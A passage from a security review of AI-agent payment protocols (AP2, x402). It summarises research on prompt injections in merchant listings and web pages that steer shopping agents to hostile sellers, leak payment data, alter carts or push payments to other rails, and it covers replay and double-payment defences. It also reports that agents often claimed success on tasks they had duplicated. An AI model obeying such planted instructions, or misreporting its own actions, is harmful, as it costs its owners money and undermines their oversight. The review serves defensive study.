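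The evidence is also limited because Aviv and colleagues built every part of the testbed themselves, as no complete public AP2 deployment was available. They also wrote a scanner to find the flaws, but it missed misleading catalogue text in every run of the layout with several sub-agents, which the camera attack uses.

Even without an attack, the payee may be unrestricted because the developer never set a limit. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) examined the two sample shopping agents that come with AP2 v0.2. The sample for purchases made while the owner is absent sets a list of allowed payees and an amount range, but the sample for purchases made while the owner is present sets no limits. AP2's tests confirm that an empty list of limits produces no violations.

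When the owner is present but the mandate has no limits, the only check on the payee is the owner's reading of the finished cart. AP2's security documentation relies on limits in the mandate to contain the damage from prompt injection, so leaving the list of limits empty removes that protection.

### Steering the agent to a hostile seller

An attacker doesn't need to falsify a payee if the agent chooses the attacker as its seller. Li and colleagues tested this by simulating a directory of x402 services. Their search tool matched each request against the names, descriptions and tags in a public catalogue, then gave a language model a shortlist of ten to pick from. They ran 15 requests in each of 12 categories, such as weather data and document generation, with three models: MiniMax-M2.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

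In one experiment, researchers added a single server to each category and wrote its description to attract the model. In another, they added one, three or five fake listings with separate web domains and realistic details. The table gives the share of decisions in which the model chose an attacker's listing.

| Attacker's listings | MiniMax-M2.7 | GPT-5.3 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, with a manipulated description | 71.8% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
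| One realistic fake | 29.3% | 26.1% | 27.1% |
| Three realistic fakes | 52.5% | 47.2% | 46.5% |
| Five realistic fakes | 63.1% | 59.4% | 58.2% |

The attacker's average share across the models rose from 27.5 per cent with one fake listing to 60.2 per cent with five. Results were similar across three companies' models, which suggests that the main cause is how the directory presents its listings.

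Li and colleagues report no test of the same server with an honest description, which would be the most useful baseline for these figures. The closest comparison is the single realistic fake, at 27.5 per cent against roughly 70 per cent for the manipulated description. A random pick from a full shortlist of ten would select one particular listing 10 per cent of the time, and one of five listings 50 per cent of the time. The manipulated description therefore had a large effect, while the five fakes gained much of their share by taking up half the list. In categories with fewer than ten services, the attacker's odds from a random pick would be higher.

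How often the models chose the attacker depended heavily on competition. With five fake listings, every model chose the attacker in 93.3 per cent of requests for document generation. In the crowded cryptocurrency category, the average was about 16 per cent. In the compliance category, no model chose the attacker when there was only one fake listing.

The experiment counted choices and involved no payments. In a real purchase, the agent would then sign a transfer to the hostile seller's address, and x402 would process it as an ordinary sale. Whether the payer lost money would depend on what the seller delivered. Creating the listings would cost almost nothing beyond hosting and domain names. Li and colleagues copied a live directory in April 2026 that had 13,760 entries. A single domain accounted for 77.5 per cent of them, so one operator could evidently register more than 10,000 entries.

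In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) earlier showed a similar effect on a shopping agent built to AP2 v0.1. The agent ran on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a small Google model from 2025, and its task was always to find basketball shoes for outdoor use. The researchers hid an instruction in one product's description telling the agent to rank that product first, and it did so in all ten trials. In ten trials without the instruction, the agent never put an unsuitable product first.

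With only ten trials, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 72 per cent. The influence was clearer in the six trials where the top product plainly conflicted with what the user wanted than in the other four, where it partly fitted the request. The text of *Whispers of Wealth* includes a baseline without an attack, although Louck and colleagues criticise the study for lacking one.

The hidden instruction changed the ranking but not the payee field. If the user accepts the recommendation, the merchant signs an accurate cart and the payment goes to the seller named in it. The user was present and had to approve the cart, so a high ranking did not guarantee a sale. The researchers measured the ranking but did not test how often people would accept the recommendation.

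Debi and colleagues also tried to make the agent disclose another customer's payment data. The agent disclosed the data in two of ten trials and made partial attempts in three more. The attacker was a user typing directly to the agent. Such an attack could change whose money the agent spends without changing the recipient.

Louck and colleagues extended this work by placing the hostile text in merchants' listings and following the attacks through to the signed cart. They used the Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents run by default. An instruction to fetch another user's payment details succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts, and one to alter the cart succeeded in 56 per cent.

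In a third attack, the merchant gave no instruction and only added a factual claim about a product's stock or its relation to an earlier model. The agent switched from the cheaper product to a more expensive one in 73.3 per cent of attempts. The cart matched the listing, so a check that compares the two would not detect the attack. The attack worked on all 17 Google models in the study, but succeeded only 1.2 per cent of the time against one model from another company.

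### Changes between approval and execution

Changing a signed payee invalidates the signature, so the remaining attacks leave the signed text unchanged and exploit what surrounds it.

The approval screen is one weak point. Aviv and colleagues list four ways in which an owner could approve one payment and authorise another:

- The screen shows a summary that differs from the fields the key signs. The firm reads "vendor-441" and signs for another payee.
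- The cart or its limits change after the owner has reviewed them but before the key signs.
- The owner's screen and the later verifier receive different signed values. This is possible because AP2 mandates use selective disclosure, a format in which the holder can reveal some signed values and withhold others.
- Malicious software places a decoy over the real approval screen, so that the owner's tap approves a mandate the owner never saw.

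The signature verifies in all four cases because it covers only the text that the key signed, which may differ from what the owner saw. Keeping language models out of the trusted surface protects the screen's code from prompt injection, but ordinary bugs and malicious software can still make the screen display the wrong thing. Aviv and colleagues rated none of these four threats as high and included none of them in their five demonstrations.

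Another weak point is that an AP2 mandate names the payee but does not contain the payee's account. Suppose the firm approves a payment to vendor-441, and a criminal then changes the supplier's bank details in the directory that the processor uses. When the processor looks up the account, it pays the criminal. The mandate verifies at every stage because nobody has altered it. A payee check, which compares the name with the account, could catch this.

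x402 does not have this gap, because the payer signs the receiving address itself. But an address means little to a human reader, so an owner is unlikely to notice a wrong one.

An attacker can also bypass the check that a bank or card company may require before releasing money, such as a one-time code or other proof that the real cardholder is present. In AP2's reference code, the shopping agent sends risk information in an unsigned field alongside the payment mandate. Aviv and colleagues played a fraudster who had a stolen card number and ran their own shopping agent. The agent reported a low risk and claimed that the cardholder had already passed the extra check. The credential provider released the payment credential, and the processor skipped the challenge.

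That demonstration involved card theft, not a change of recipient. The same unsigned field would also help an attacker redirect a payment, because the request for a code often shows the cardholder the payee and the amount. The test covered only AP2's own components, so it does not show whether a card network's separate fraud checks would have caught the payment.

### A valid token in another merchant's hands

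Payment companies serve many merchants from the same systems, so a mistake there can send one merchant's token to another. Aviv and colleagues demonstrated this with a credential provider that served several merchants. The provider stored each payment token under a transaction reference but did not record which merchant the reference belonged to.

A small merchant with a legitimate account on the platform collected transaction references during its own checkouts and presented them to the provider. For each reference, the provider confirmed that the request came through a valid merchant channel, found a matching approval and returned the token, which in one case belonged to a rival shop's customer.

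The customer's mandate and the small merchant's connection to the provider were both genuine, but the provider had never compared them. Its records would not help much in a later investigation, because they showed that the platform had issued a token but not which merchant received it.

This demonstration shows that a merchant could steal the token, but not that it could collect the money. AP2 has the merchant's processor confirm that a token belongs to the order being processed, which stops the small merchant from spending a token meant for its rival. But if the processor skips this check because it assumes the provider has already done it, the customer's payment can go to the wrong shop.

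In another of their demonstrations, a shop's competitor reached the credential provider through a shared layer of software tools. The competitor registered a price-quoting tool under almost the same name as the official one, and some shopping agents' requests went to it instead. The tool returned correct prices, so nothing looked wrong, but each request revealed details of a live transaction. The competitor then used those details to call functions reserved for the credential provider. The provider accepted the calls without checking the caller's role because they came through a channel it trusted. The attack needed both steps, since the leaked details gave no authority and the reserved functions were useless without a live transaction.

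The same uncertainty can arise legally in marketplaces. The mandate may name only the marketplace, which then chooses one of many sellers to supply the goods. If vendor-441 sold through such a marketplace, the firm could sign a mandate naming the marketplace and a different seller could fill the order. The signatures would all be correct, but none would identify that seller. Aviv and colleagues rated this threat below their high band.

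Web shops made a related mistake long before AI agents. *How to Shop for Free Online* (Rui Wang, Shuo Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes shops that used a third-party cashier such as PayPal or Amazon Payments. In one case, a dishonest shopper could open a seller account with the cashier, pay into that account and present the cashier's genuine confirmation to the shop. The shop verified the cashier's signature but did not check who had received the money, so it treated the order as paid.

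The shop lost the goods in that case, whereas a stolen AP2 token would put the customer or the rival shop at risk. Both flaws come from accepting a valid message from a shared payment company without checking which merchant it concerns.

### Attempts on the live web

Google searched the public web for prompt injections and published its findings in April 2026 as *AI threats in the wild*. The search covered Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot, and looked for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI". Google used Gemini to classify each match by intent and had people review the results. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A smaller number were meant to steal data or delete files.

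Google's published categories do not include payment fraud. Malicious injections increased by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute number and described the attempts as unsophisticated. The archive also leaves out most social media and every page behind a login, so the scan could not have detected injections there.

The evidence that web pages target agents able to make payments comes from security companies, which sell protection against such attacks. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live pages that one of these companies, Forcepoint, found in April 2026. Two were designed to obtain money. One contained a hidden instruction to send $5,000 through a PayPal link, with directions for completing the payment. The other used hidden page data to direct agents to a donation link at Stripe, a payment processor.

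Sewani regards the PayPal page as a working attack because its instructions are specific. They show what the page's author wanted, but not that any agent obeyed. Some other pages in the same collection contained instructions to write a poem about corn or repeat the word "cows", which fits Google's impression that many authors are experimenting or joking.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives four examples of attempts to trigger payments or lead users to fraudulent payment links. One page told the agent to sign its user up for a paid "pro plan". The page belonged to the seller, so the attacker only had to get the visiting agent to make a purchase and did not have to replace a payee.

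By July the attempts looked more organised. *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money* (Paganini, 2026) reported two campaigns that Zscaler, another security company, had found. One targeted AI coding assistants with documentation for a fake Python library. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reported that the attackers first pushed their pages up the search results for agents to find. Zscaler traced ten code repositories to the same account, according to SC Media. The related websites carried requests for small payments on pretexts such as settling a copyright dispute or downloading a market analysis.

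Small payments suit this kind of fraud because they are less likely to trigger a check. The firm's agent might have to ask before sending $5,000 to a stranger, but it could pay a few dollars for a software library without exceeding any limit on the amount.

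## What goes wrong when a payment is moved to another rail?

The firm authorised its agent to pay 150.00 EUR to vendor-441 by SEPA Instant. If the agent sends the same value as digital currency, the supplier may still receive it, but the payment skips the bank's checks and the bank can't help recover it. A spending limit and a list of approved payees would both allow this payment, because the value and the payee are unchanged. An attacker might cause the switch in order to avoid the bank's checks. The agent might also switch rails unprompted, because the other rail was cheaper or came first in a list.

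There is much less evidence for this failure than for replay or recipient substitution. *A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement* (Das, 2026), an untested single-author draft, names rail substitution as a threat, but none of the three security studies of x402 demonstrates it. The known cases are worked examples rather than reported incidents.

### Same payee, same amount, different payment

When payer and payee hold accounts at the same bank, the bank can pay by book transfer, lowering one balance and raising the other without any money leaving the bank. Suppose vendor-441 has one account at the firm's bank and another elsewhere, and the agent has authority for book transfers only. A payment system that checks the payee and amount but not the rail would let the agent send an instant payment to the outside account. The firm's bank can often correct a mistake in its own books, but after an instant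 payment it has to ask the other bank for help recovering the money, which the recipient may already have spent.

Moving a purchase from a card to a stablecoin (a currency-pegged token such as USDC) shifts the risk of non-delivery to the buyer. For example, a consumer's agent is allowed to buy headphones for 40 dollars by card, but the shop persuades it to send 40 USDC instead. If the headphones never arrive, a card payer could dispute the charge. Wang and colleagues point out that x402 settlements are effectively irreversible and have no dispute procedure.

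Sending a payment on the wrong blockchain can leave the money where no one can access it. *Authorizing AI Agents on Payment Rails That Don't Forgive*, a newsletter essay, describes an agent that pays suppliers in USDC. It takes an approved address from its records, picks a chain and sends a normal amount. The transfer passes a trial run and goes through, but the supplier controls that address only on a different chain. The risk is lower with personal wallets, because one private key usually works at the same address on every Ethereum-compatible chain. An exchange's deposit address or a company's shared-control wallet may work on only one.

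A payment can also go wrong if it uses the wrong token contract. In the same essay, a supplier expects USDC issued directly on its chain but receives USDC.e, a version carried over from another chain. The supplier's systems may not support USDC.e.

A different contract can also change what the amount means, because x402 states prices in a token's smallest units. USDC has six decimal places, so 1,000 units are worth a tenth of a cent, while 1,000 units of a dollar token with two decimal places would be worth 10 dollars. x402's *Quickstart for Buyers* includes sample code meant to find services costing less than 10 cents. It keeps those priced below 100,000 units without checking which token the price is in. A service priced at 99,999 units of the two-decimal token would pass this filter but cost almost 1,000 dollars. The code only filters search results, so the agent would still have to hold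 that token and agree to pay.

Changing the processor can change whose software checks a payment, even if the payee, amount and chain stay the same. In x402, the seller picks the processor, called a facilitator. The signature for a fixed-price USDC payment on Base does not identify the facilitator, but on Solana the payer signs a transaction that includes the account the facilitator will use to pay the network fee. Wang and colleagues found 49 breaches of their eight security rules across the 15 facilitators, and every facilitator broke at least one rule. At one of the busiest, an attacker could make the facilitator's account send a transaction of the attacker's choosing. That flaw put the facilitator's funds at risk, not the payer's, but it shows that facilitators are not interchangeable.

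A refund and a charge can also name the same shop, card and amount while moving money in opposite directions. If a payment system accepted a shop's authority to refund 40 dollars as authority for any 40-dollar operation on that card, the shop's agent could charge the customer another 40 dollars instead of refunding them. The customer would then be 80 dollars worse off than if they had received the refund. The card network stays the same, so this is a change of operation within a rail.

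Currency exchange adds the risk that only half of a payment happens. If the firm pays euros so that a supplier receives dollars, one transfer takes the euros and another delivers the dollars. If only the first settles, the firm has paid but the supplier has received nothing. Banks have known about this risk since 1974, when German regulators closed the Herstatt bank after its trading partners had paid it Deutschmarks but before it had paid them dollars.

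*SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) sets a related requirement for agent tasks that are approved on one system and paid for on another. The two systems must reach matching outcomes and have consistent rules for expiry and refunds. The paper does not examine currency exchange itself.

### What the payer gives up

Payment rails differ in how long payers have to notice a mistake and what legal remedies they have afterwards. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an alert from the law firm Goodwin, sets out which US rules apply to payments by agents.

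| | Card | Bank debit | Instant bank transfer | Stablecoin through x402 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Approval in seconds, money to the merchant later | Usually one to three working days | Seconds; at most ten in the EU | Usually seconds |
| Reversal | Dispute through the card issuer | Some returns, for days or months | A request that the recipient's side may refuse | None once final |
| Screening | Issuer's fraud checks at approval | Time for checks before settlement | Seconds at most | Whatever the facilitator, wallet or token contract applies |
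| Limits | Credit line or card limit | Set by the bank or the debit agreement | UK £1 million, US $10 million, no scheme cap in the EU; banks often set less | Wallet balance, unless the owner sets a cap |
| US protection | Consumers can dispute goods not delivered as agreed | Consumers are covered for unauthorised transfers | The same for consumers; state commercial law for firms | No chargeback |
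| EU protection | Refund of unauthorised payments | Consumers can also reclaim a debit within eight weeks | Refund of unauthorised payments; check of name against account | A right to redeem the token with its issuer, not to recall a payment |
| UK protection | Credit card issuer shares liability for items costing over £100 and up to £30,000 | Refund of debits taken in error | Up to £85,000 back for many victims of payment scams | Outside the scam reimbursement rule |

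Much of this protection is for consumers, so the firm would not get it. The EU's eight-week refund does not cover debits under the separate business-to-business scheme. The UK's reimbursement rule covers very small businesses but not larger ones, and it was written for people deceived by a fraudster, so it does not clearly cover a deceived agent. For the firm, the rails differ mainly in whether there is time to stop a payment and whether the firm can ask anyone to return it.

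See and Tan (2026), in *Compliance-Aware Agentic Payments on Stablecoin Rails*, note regulators' concern that instant schemes also leave less time to screen for sanctions and stop a prohibited transfer. The EU has responded by having banks check their own customers against its sanctions lists at least daily, instead of checking each instant payment against them.

See and Tan built a demonstration in which a program on the blockchain runs sanctions and source-of-funds checks before a stablecoin transfer settles. A payment that passes goes through at once. If the program needs more evidence, the agent can send part of the money and place the rest in escrow until the evidence arrives. An ordinary x402 payment includes no such checks, so moving a payment from a bank to x402 could bypass the bank's screening. That would give a criminal a reason to make the agent switch rails even if the payee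 and amount stayed the same.

### Who bears the loss

In the United States, the consequences depend first on whether the law treats the payment as authorised. Goodwin explains that under Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, a payment counts as authorised if the consumer gave the agent credentials to pay, even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. A consumer who allowed only small debits would therefore probably have no claim against the bank if the agent sent an instant transfer.

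When the customer is a firm, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted, lets it agree on a security procedure with its bank. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the firm even if nobody authorised it. But the bank must also have followed any written instruction from the firm restricting which payment orders it may accept. An American firm that wants to rule out a rail therefore has good reason to give its bank that instruction in writing, as well as telling its agent.

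Credit cards give the payer more protection. A card payment also counts as authorised if the agent had apparent authority, but the consumer can still dispute the charge if the goods did not arrive as agreed. Goodwin notes that the merchant usually bears the loss in practice. If the same purchase moves to a stablecoin, the consumer has to pursue the merchant directly or claim against the company that provides the agent.

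Claims against the agent's provider are the least settled. No US statute specifically decides them, so courts have to look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Visa requires providers of agent payments to register, verify the user's instructions and enforce limits that match them. Those rules apply only on Visa's network, so they would not cover a payment that the agent moved to a blockchain. Even on the network, following them does not protect a provider from its customers' claims.

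In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) argues that no current rule settles who pays when an agent stays within its spending authority but goes against its owner's wishes. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November, keeps existing card dispute rights and requires a person to approve every purchase. Wagman expects that approval step to disappear and suggests placing losses on whichever party could have prevented them most cheaply. When an agent uses a rail its owner had forbidden, that party would often be the wallet or agent provider, which can block a rail with a setting. The bank or merchant may never learn that the owner had forbidden it.

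### How an agent comes to choose a rail

An x402 seller can answer a request with several payment options, each with its own network, token, amount and receiving address. *Introducing x402 V2* (Reppel, Roscoe and Nickerson, 2025) describes a single format for many blockchains that can also accommodate processors for cards, SEPA and ACH (the American system for bank debits and credits). Sellers can also change the receiving address with each request. The documentation for the Machine Payments Protocol, a rival to x402, shows how one web address can accept stablecoins, cards and Bitcoin. The options in a single reply can therefore differ in whether the agent could dispute the payment.

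Often the software picks a payment option before a language model has compared the options. The default rule in x402's original JavaScript package takes the first option priced in USDC, or the first option of any kind if none uses USDC. It checks the network only if the developer specifies one. The seller writes the list of options, so it can influence the choice by changing their order.

Other software gives the payer more control. By default, *x402-types 1.5.0*, a Rust library, selects payment methods in the order the payer's developer registered them. The developer can also list preferred chains, but if the seller offers none of them, the library uses the first available option. An agent set to prefer Base can therefore still pay on another chain it supports.

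The sample code in the x402 guide for buyers uses one line and one private key to register "eip155:*", which covers every Ethereum-compatible network. If the developer also registers the "upto" scheme, the seller's reply determines whether the agent signs a fixed payment or a spending cap. A seller could then obtain an authorisation that allows repeated debits, even though the chain, token and payee are the ones the owner expected.

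*The "Payment" HTTP Authentication Scheme* (Ryan, Moxey and colleagues, 2026), a draft web standard from Tempo Labs and Stripe, lets a buyer state which payment methods it accepts. If the buyer states none, the server must assume that any method is acceptable. Even when the buyer states preferences, the server may ignore them if it has no matching option. The checks that the draft tells buyers to make before paying cover the amount, recipient, currency and validity period, but not the payment method. The draft does recommend that buyers choose among several offers according to the user's preferences.

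A seller can exploit this freedom without deceiving the agent. It could charge 40 dollars by card or 38 USDC for the same headphones. An agent told to find the lowest price would pay in USDC, saving its owner two dollars but giving up the right to dispute the purchase. Some owners would accept that trade, but an agent given only a budget can't determine whether its owner would.

### What already stops a switch

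Some attempts to move a payment to another rail fail because the signed data specifies the rail, as in a signed USDC transfer on Base. On Solana, the signed transaction specifies the token and both accounts. These protections start only when the agent signs, so they don't help if the seller's reply has already directed the agent to the wrong chain.

Facilitators also check payments. Wang and colleagues altered payments in several ways, including changing the network, and sent them to the 15 facilitators. Only one broke the rule that a payment must match the seller's terms, and the fault they describe concerned the payment scheme, not the network. They do not list a swapped token contract among their tests. According to Coinbase's *Network support*, the company's facilitator accepts every token that follows the common ERC-20 standard on its Ethereum-compatible networks, so the facilitator's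 approval does not show that a payment was in USDC.

Facilitators compare the payment with what the seller asked for, so a payment on a rail that the owner forbade will pass if the seller requested that rail. The draft by Ryan and colleagues has the same limitation. It requires the server to tie each payment request to one method and reject a response that changes it, which prevents a switch after the offer but does not affect which methods the seller offers.

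The payer's software can block the rest. The sample client in Base's *Call a paid service* pays only if the request is for USDC on one test network and stays within limits for each request and for the whole session. A developer can also leave a payment method unregistered, or keep no money on other chains, which is crude but doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

Where an owner does want several rails, Goodwin recommends pausing for confirmation before making a payment on a new one. The newsletter essay suggests sending a tiny test payment first and asking the recipient, through a separate trusted channel, whether it arrived. A test payment would have caught the supplier's wrong-chain address. This check makes sense for a large invoice but not for an x402 purchase that costs a fraction of a cent, and it offers no protection if the attacker controls the confirmation channel.

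### Why there are no measurements

The x402 studies by Li and colleagues and by Ling and colleagues looked for other attacks. Wang and colleagues came closest by sending altered payments, but they tested whether facilitators detect a mismatch, not whether an agent can be led to use a rail its owner had ruled out.

Public blockchain records aren't enough to show that a payment was moved to another rail. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other authorised USDC transfer, so its count of such payments is only an upper bound. The blockchain also doesn't record which options the seller offered or which rails the owner allowed. To recognise a substitution, an investigator would need the seller's reply, the agent's logs and the owner's instructions.

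In a simpler, controlled experiment, researchers could offer agents the same item over two rails, tell them to use only one, and vary the order, price and wording of the offers. The share of purchases made on the forbidden rail would directly measure, for the first time, how easily a seller can move an agent's payment to another rail.

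## How is an authorisation made to work only once?

A server can accept each authorisation once only if it keeps a record of those it has already accepted. The obvious method is to look up the token's nonce, pay if the nonce is absent, and then write it down. This fails when two requests arrive together. Suppose the firm's payment service receives two copies of the 150.00 EUR payment to vendor-441, two milliseconds apart:

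| Time | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Lookup finds no nonce | |
| 2 ms | | Lookup finds no nonce |
| 5 ms | Service sends 150.00 EUR | |
| 7 ms | | Service sends 150.00 EUR |
| 9 ms | Service writes the nonce | |
| 11 ms | | Service finds the nonce already written, too late |

Writing the nonce before paying makes a double payment less likely but still possible, because the system can look up the nonce for a second copy of the authorisation before it has written the nonce from the first. The lookup and the write have to be a single database operation that nothing can interrupt, which adds the nonce and reports whether it was already there. However many copies arrive at once, the database then reports only one as new.

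Consume-once enforcement then has four steps:

1. Check the signature, the expiry and the payment details. A request that fails here leaves the record untouched, so nobody can use up a nonce by sending a malformed copy.
2. Claim the nonce in one indivisible operation. If the claim fails, do not pay.
3. Send the payment.
4. Store the result beside the nonce, so that a later copy gets the original answer.

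A token contract on a blockchain can do the last three steps in one transaction because it keeps both the nonces and the balances. A payment service that calls an outside bank or card processor can't, because its database and the processor's change at different times, and the service can crash between the two changes.

### Crashes between the claim and the payment

If the service marks the nonce as used and crashes before sending the money, every retry is rejected because the nonce is already used, and vendor-441 never gets its 150.00 EUR. If the service pays first and crashes before marking the nonce as used, the next retry pays vendor-441 again.

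Claiming the nonce before paying is the safer order, since the firm can still pay an unpaid invoice but may not be able to recover an instant transfer. However, after a restart the service may find a claimed nonce with no recorded result, which could mean that the money never left or that it left and the reply was lost.

*TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 200-dollar hotel payment. A travel agent's software requests the payment, the provider does not answer in time, and the business pauses the agent. Pausing stops new requests but does not cancel the one already sent, which may complete minutes later. The business needs to know whether any more money can move under the old authority, and also which payments happened. Even if no more money can move because the hotel has already been paid, the business's records are incomplete until it receives the missing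 reply or confirms the payment another way.

In Nandi and colleagues' design, the service records each payment before giving it any authority, writes a lasting claim before sending the payment, and asks the provider for the outcome if no reply arrives. They used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that a service following these rules can account for every payment. The proofs assume, among other things, that the provider reports truthfully and that every payment goes through the service.

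### The pending state

Both crash cases become manageable if the record has a state for "claimed, outcome unknown".

| State | What the record shows | What a retry gets |
|---|---|---|
| Unused | No claim | A claim, then payment |
| Pending | A claim but no result | No new payment; the service looks up the first one |
| Paid | The provider's confirmation | The original receipt |
| Certainly not paid | Proof that the first attempt failed and cannot succeed later | One new attempt |

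After a restart, the service goes through its pending entries and queries the provider about each one using its original reference. If the provider confirms the payment, the entry becomes "paid" and no retry can charge the firm again. If the payment definitely failed, the firm can try again. Until the service gets one of those answers, the entry stays pending and the money stays reserved.

A search that finds nothing does not prove that the first request failed, because the request may still be on its way. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) therefore requires certified evidence that nothing happened, plus a "delivery fence", a lasting block that stops the original request from taking effect if it arrives late, before the system can release the reservation or permit one successor. The tests included 30 races in which requests to confirm and cancel a Stripe payment overlapped, and 10 recoveries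 from crashes during Stripe payments. None produced a duplicate.

Nandi and colleagues tested their own service against a simulated provider, using 864 generated sequences of events. The service resolved 768 and correctly left 96 unresolved. In a separate test, the service stopped after claiming a payment but before sending it, and it kept the payment open instead of reporting the books as closed. Running several workers at once exposed a bug in which two status reports from the provider could arrive in the wrong order, so that an old report seemed to contradict a newer one. The researchers fixed this by making each status check and its database update a single operation.

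When the provider offers no reliable lookup, Tong and colleagues allow no automatic retry or replacement in the pending state, so the invoice may wait until someone at the firm calls the bank.

### Why the agent's own key is not enough

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that, without these measures, an agent cannot guarantee a single payment by checking whether the first one arrived and retrying only if it did not. The proof assumes that requests can arrive late and that there is no known limit on the delay.

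The proof compares a first request that the network has lost for good with one that will take effect after a long delay. Until the delayed request takes effect, every check the agent makes returns the same answer in both cases. An agent that always finishes the job when the request is lost must retry at some point, so it also retries when the request is only delayed, and the original then arrives as well. If the agent finishes within time T and the provider's records lag by λ, any delay longer than T + λ produces a duplicate.

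An idempotency key prevents a retry from causing a second payment if the provider acts on each key at most once and returns the original result for repeats. The delayed original request and the retry carry the same key, so only one of them can trigger a payment.

Li, of Microsoft, tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services for billing, email, social media posts and other tasks. The six strongest models almost always checked before retrying. The table shows how often they still duplicated an action when their instructions were to do everything exactly once.

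| What went wrong | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The action succeeded but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| The request timed out and took effect later | 56% |
| The network delivered one request twice | 74% |

In a further experiment with four models, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 per cent when every service accepted idempotency keys. Waiting before checking was less effective. When requests took effect between 40 seconds and two hours after being sent, waiting an hour avoided duplicates and finished the task in 84 per cent of runs, at an average of 50 simulated minutes per run. Offering keys did so in 92 per cent of runs, in under a minute.

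The 56 and 74 per cent show what happens to an agent that pays through an interface without keys. They are not estimates of double charges, because most of these actions were not payments and the simulated billing service already accepted keys in the original setup. The agents' reports were little help in detecting duplicates, because in 90 per cent of the runs with a duplicate the agent reported the task as completed.

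An agent that chooses its own keys may not keep them the same between attempts. In the late-arrival tests with keys available, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. In another 56 retries, the agent had sent its first attempt without a key, and 68 per cent of those retries caused a duplicate. Twice the agent made up a new key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both times the action happened twice. Li suggests that the software around the model should fix one key for each intended action and override any key the model supplies. For the firm, that key could come from the supplier and invoice number.

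A dishonest client can attach a new key to every copy of the same payment. The seller's record therefore has to use an identifier from the signed payment, which the client cannot change without invalidating the signature.

An honest agent may also give up on a payment and request a replacement under a new key. Tong and colleagues prevent a double payment by keeping the original and its replacement under one reservation and putting the delivery fence in place before the replacement starts.

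### Replay at a second processor

A record stops a repeated payment only if the repeat is checked against it. Suppose the firm's agent sends the invoice through one processor, gets no reply and tries another. The second processor has no record of the nonce or the idempotency key, so it pays, even though the first has already paid. Each processor's record shows one payment, but vendor-441 has received 300.00 EUR in total.

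A copied token can also work more than once inside one company. IETF's *RFC 9449*, an internet standard for access tokens, warns that strict single-use checks may not be feasible when several servers behind one address share no state. The token could then work once on each server.

For fixed-price x402 payments in USDC, every facilitator has to settle through the USDC contract, so a second facilitator cannot debit the payer again on the same nonce. Two banks share no such settlement point, so the firm would need its own payment service to hold the record of used authorisations and all the credentials, leaving the agent no direct access to either bank. Alternatively, the firm could use an authorisation token that only one named processor will accept, which is a form of binding.

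Audit reports cannot show whether a payment bypassed the record. Nandi and colleagues compared two histories with identical visible reports, one of which included a payment made outside the service. Any test that used only those reports had to produce the same result for both histories. A signature on a report identifies who made it but does not show whether they left anything out.

### How long must the record last?

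A server can delete a nonce once it would reject the token for being too old anyway. The x402 researchers Li and colleagues turned this into a theorem about replay. Suppose a server first accepts a payment at time t, and three conditions hold:

- The server claims the pair of payment identifier and resource identifier in one indivisible step before it grants access.
- It keeps that claim for a period called TTL, short for "time to live".
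- It rejects any payment whose timestamp differs from the current time by more than W, the freshness window, and W is shorter than TTL.

The theorem then states that a replay cannot succeed while the record lasts:

`Pr[replay succeeds at time t′] = 0, for t < t′ ≤ t + TTL`

Once the record expires, the proof relies on the timestamp, which by then should be more than W old.

The proof assumes that the payment's timestamp is close to the time of first use. The next table shows what happens when the record is too short, and when the payer gives the payment a future timestamp. In each case, the freshness window is 60 seconds and the server first accepts the payment at second 0.

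| Timestamp | Record kept for | Server accepts the timestamp until | When a replay works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second 0 | 90 s | Second 60 | Never |
| Second 0 | 30 s | Second 60 | Between seconds 30 and 60 |
| Second 60 | 90 s | Second 120 | Between seconds 90 and 120 |

The last row meets the theorem's conditions, and a replay still works after the record expires. This is consistent with the theorem, whose guarantee ends when the record expires, but it contradicts the proof's remark that the two defences together protect for longer. The payer writes the timestamp, and a payer who wants free deliveries has a reason to set it in the future. A server can close the gap by keeping records for more than twice the freshness window, or by keeping each record until the server would no longer accept its token.

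If the server claims the payment and resource as a pair, one payment could open several resources, once each. Li and colleagues therefore have the server check that the signed resource matches the request before claiming the pair. Current x402 signatures do not cover the resource, so a server using them would do better to claim the payment identifier alone.

Their sample code also has the crash problem described above. It claims the payment before the facilitator verifies it, and does not release the claim if verification fails. A brief fault at the facilitator could therefore lock out an honest buyer until the record expires.

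### Short expiry and tokens tied to a key

A short expiry stops old copies of an authorisation from working but does little against automated replay. Li and colleagues sent a thousand simultaneous copies to a live test service, and a sixty-second expiry would leave ample time for that.

One of two common ways to tie a token to its holder's key is mutual TLS, in which the client proves its identity with a certificate when it opens an encrypted connection. *RFC 8705*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, describes how to tie an access token to that certificate so the server can check whether the client presenting the token is the one that received it.

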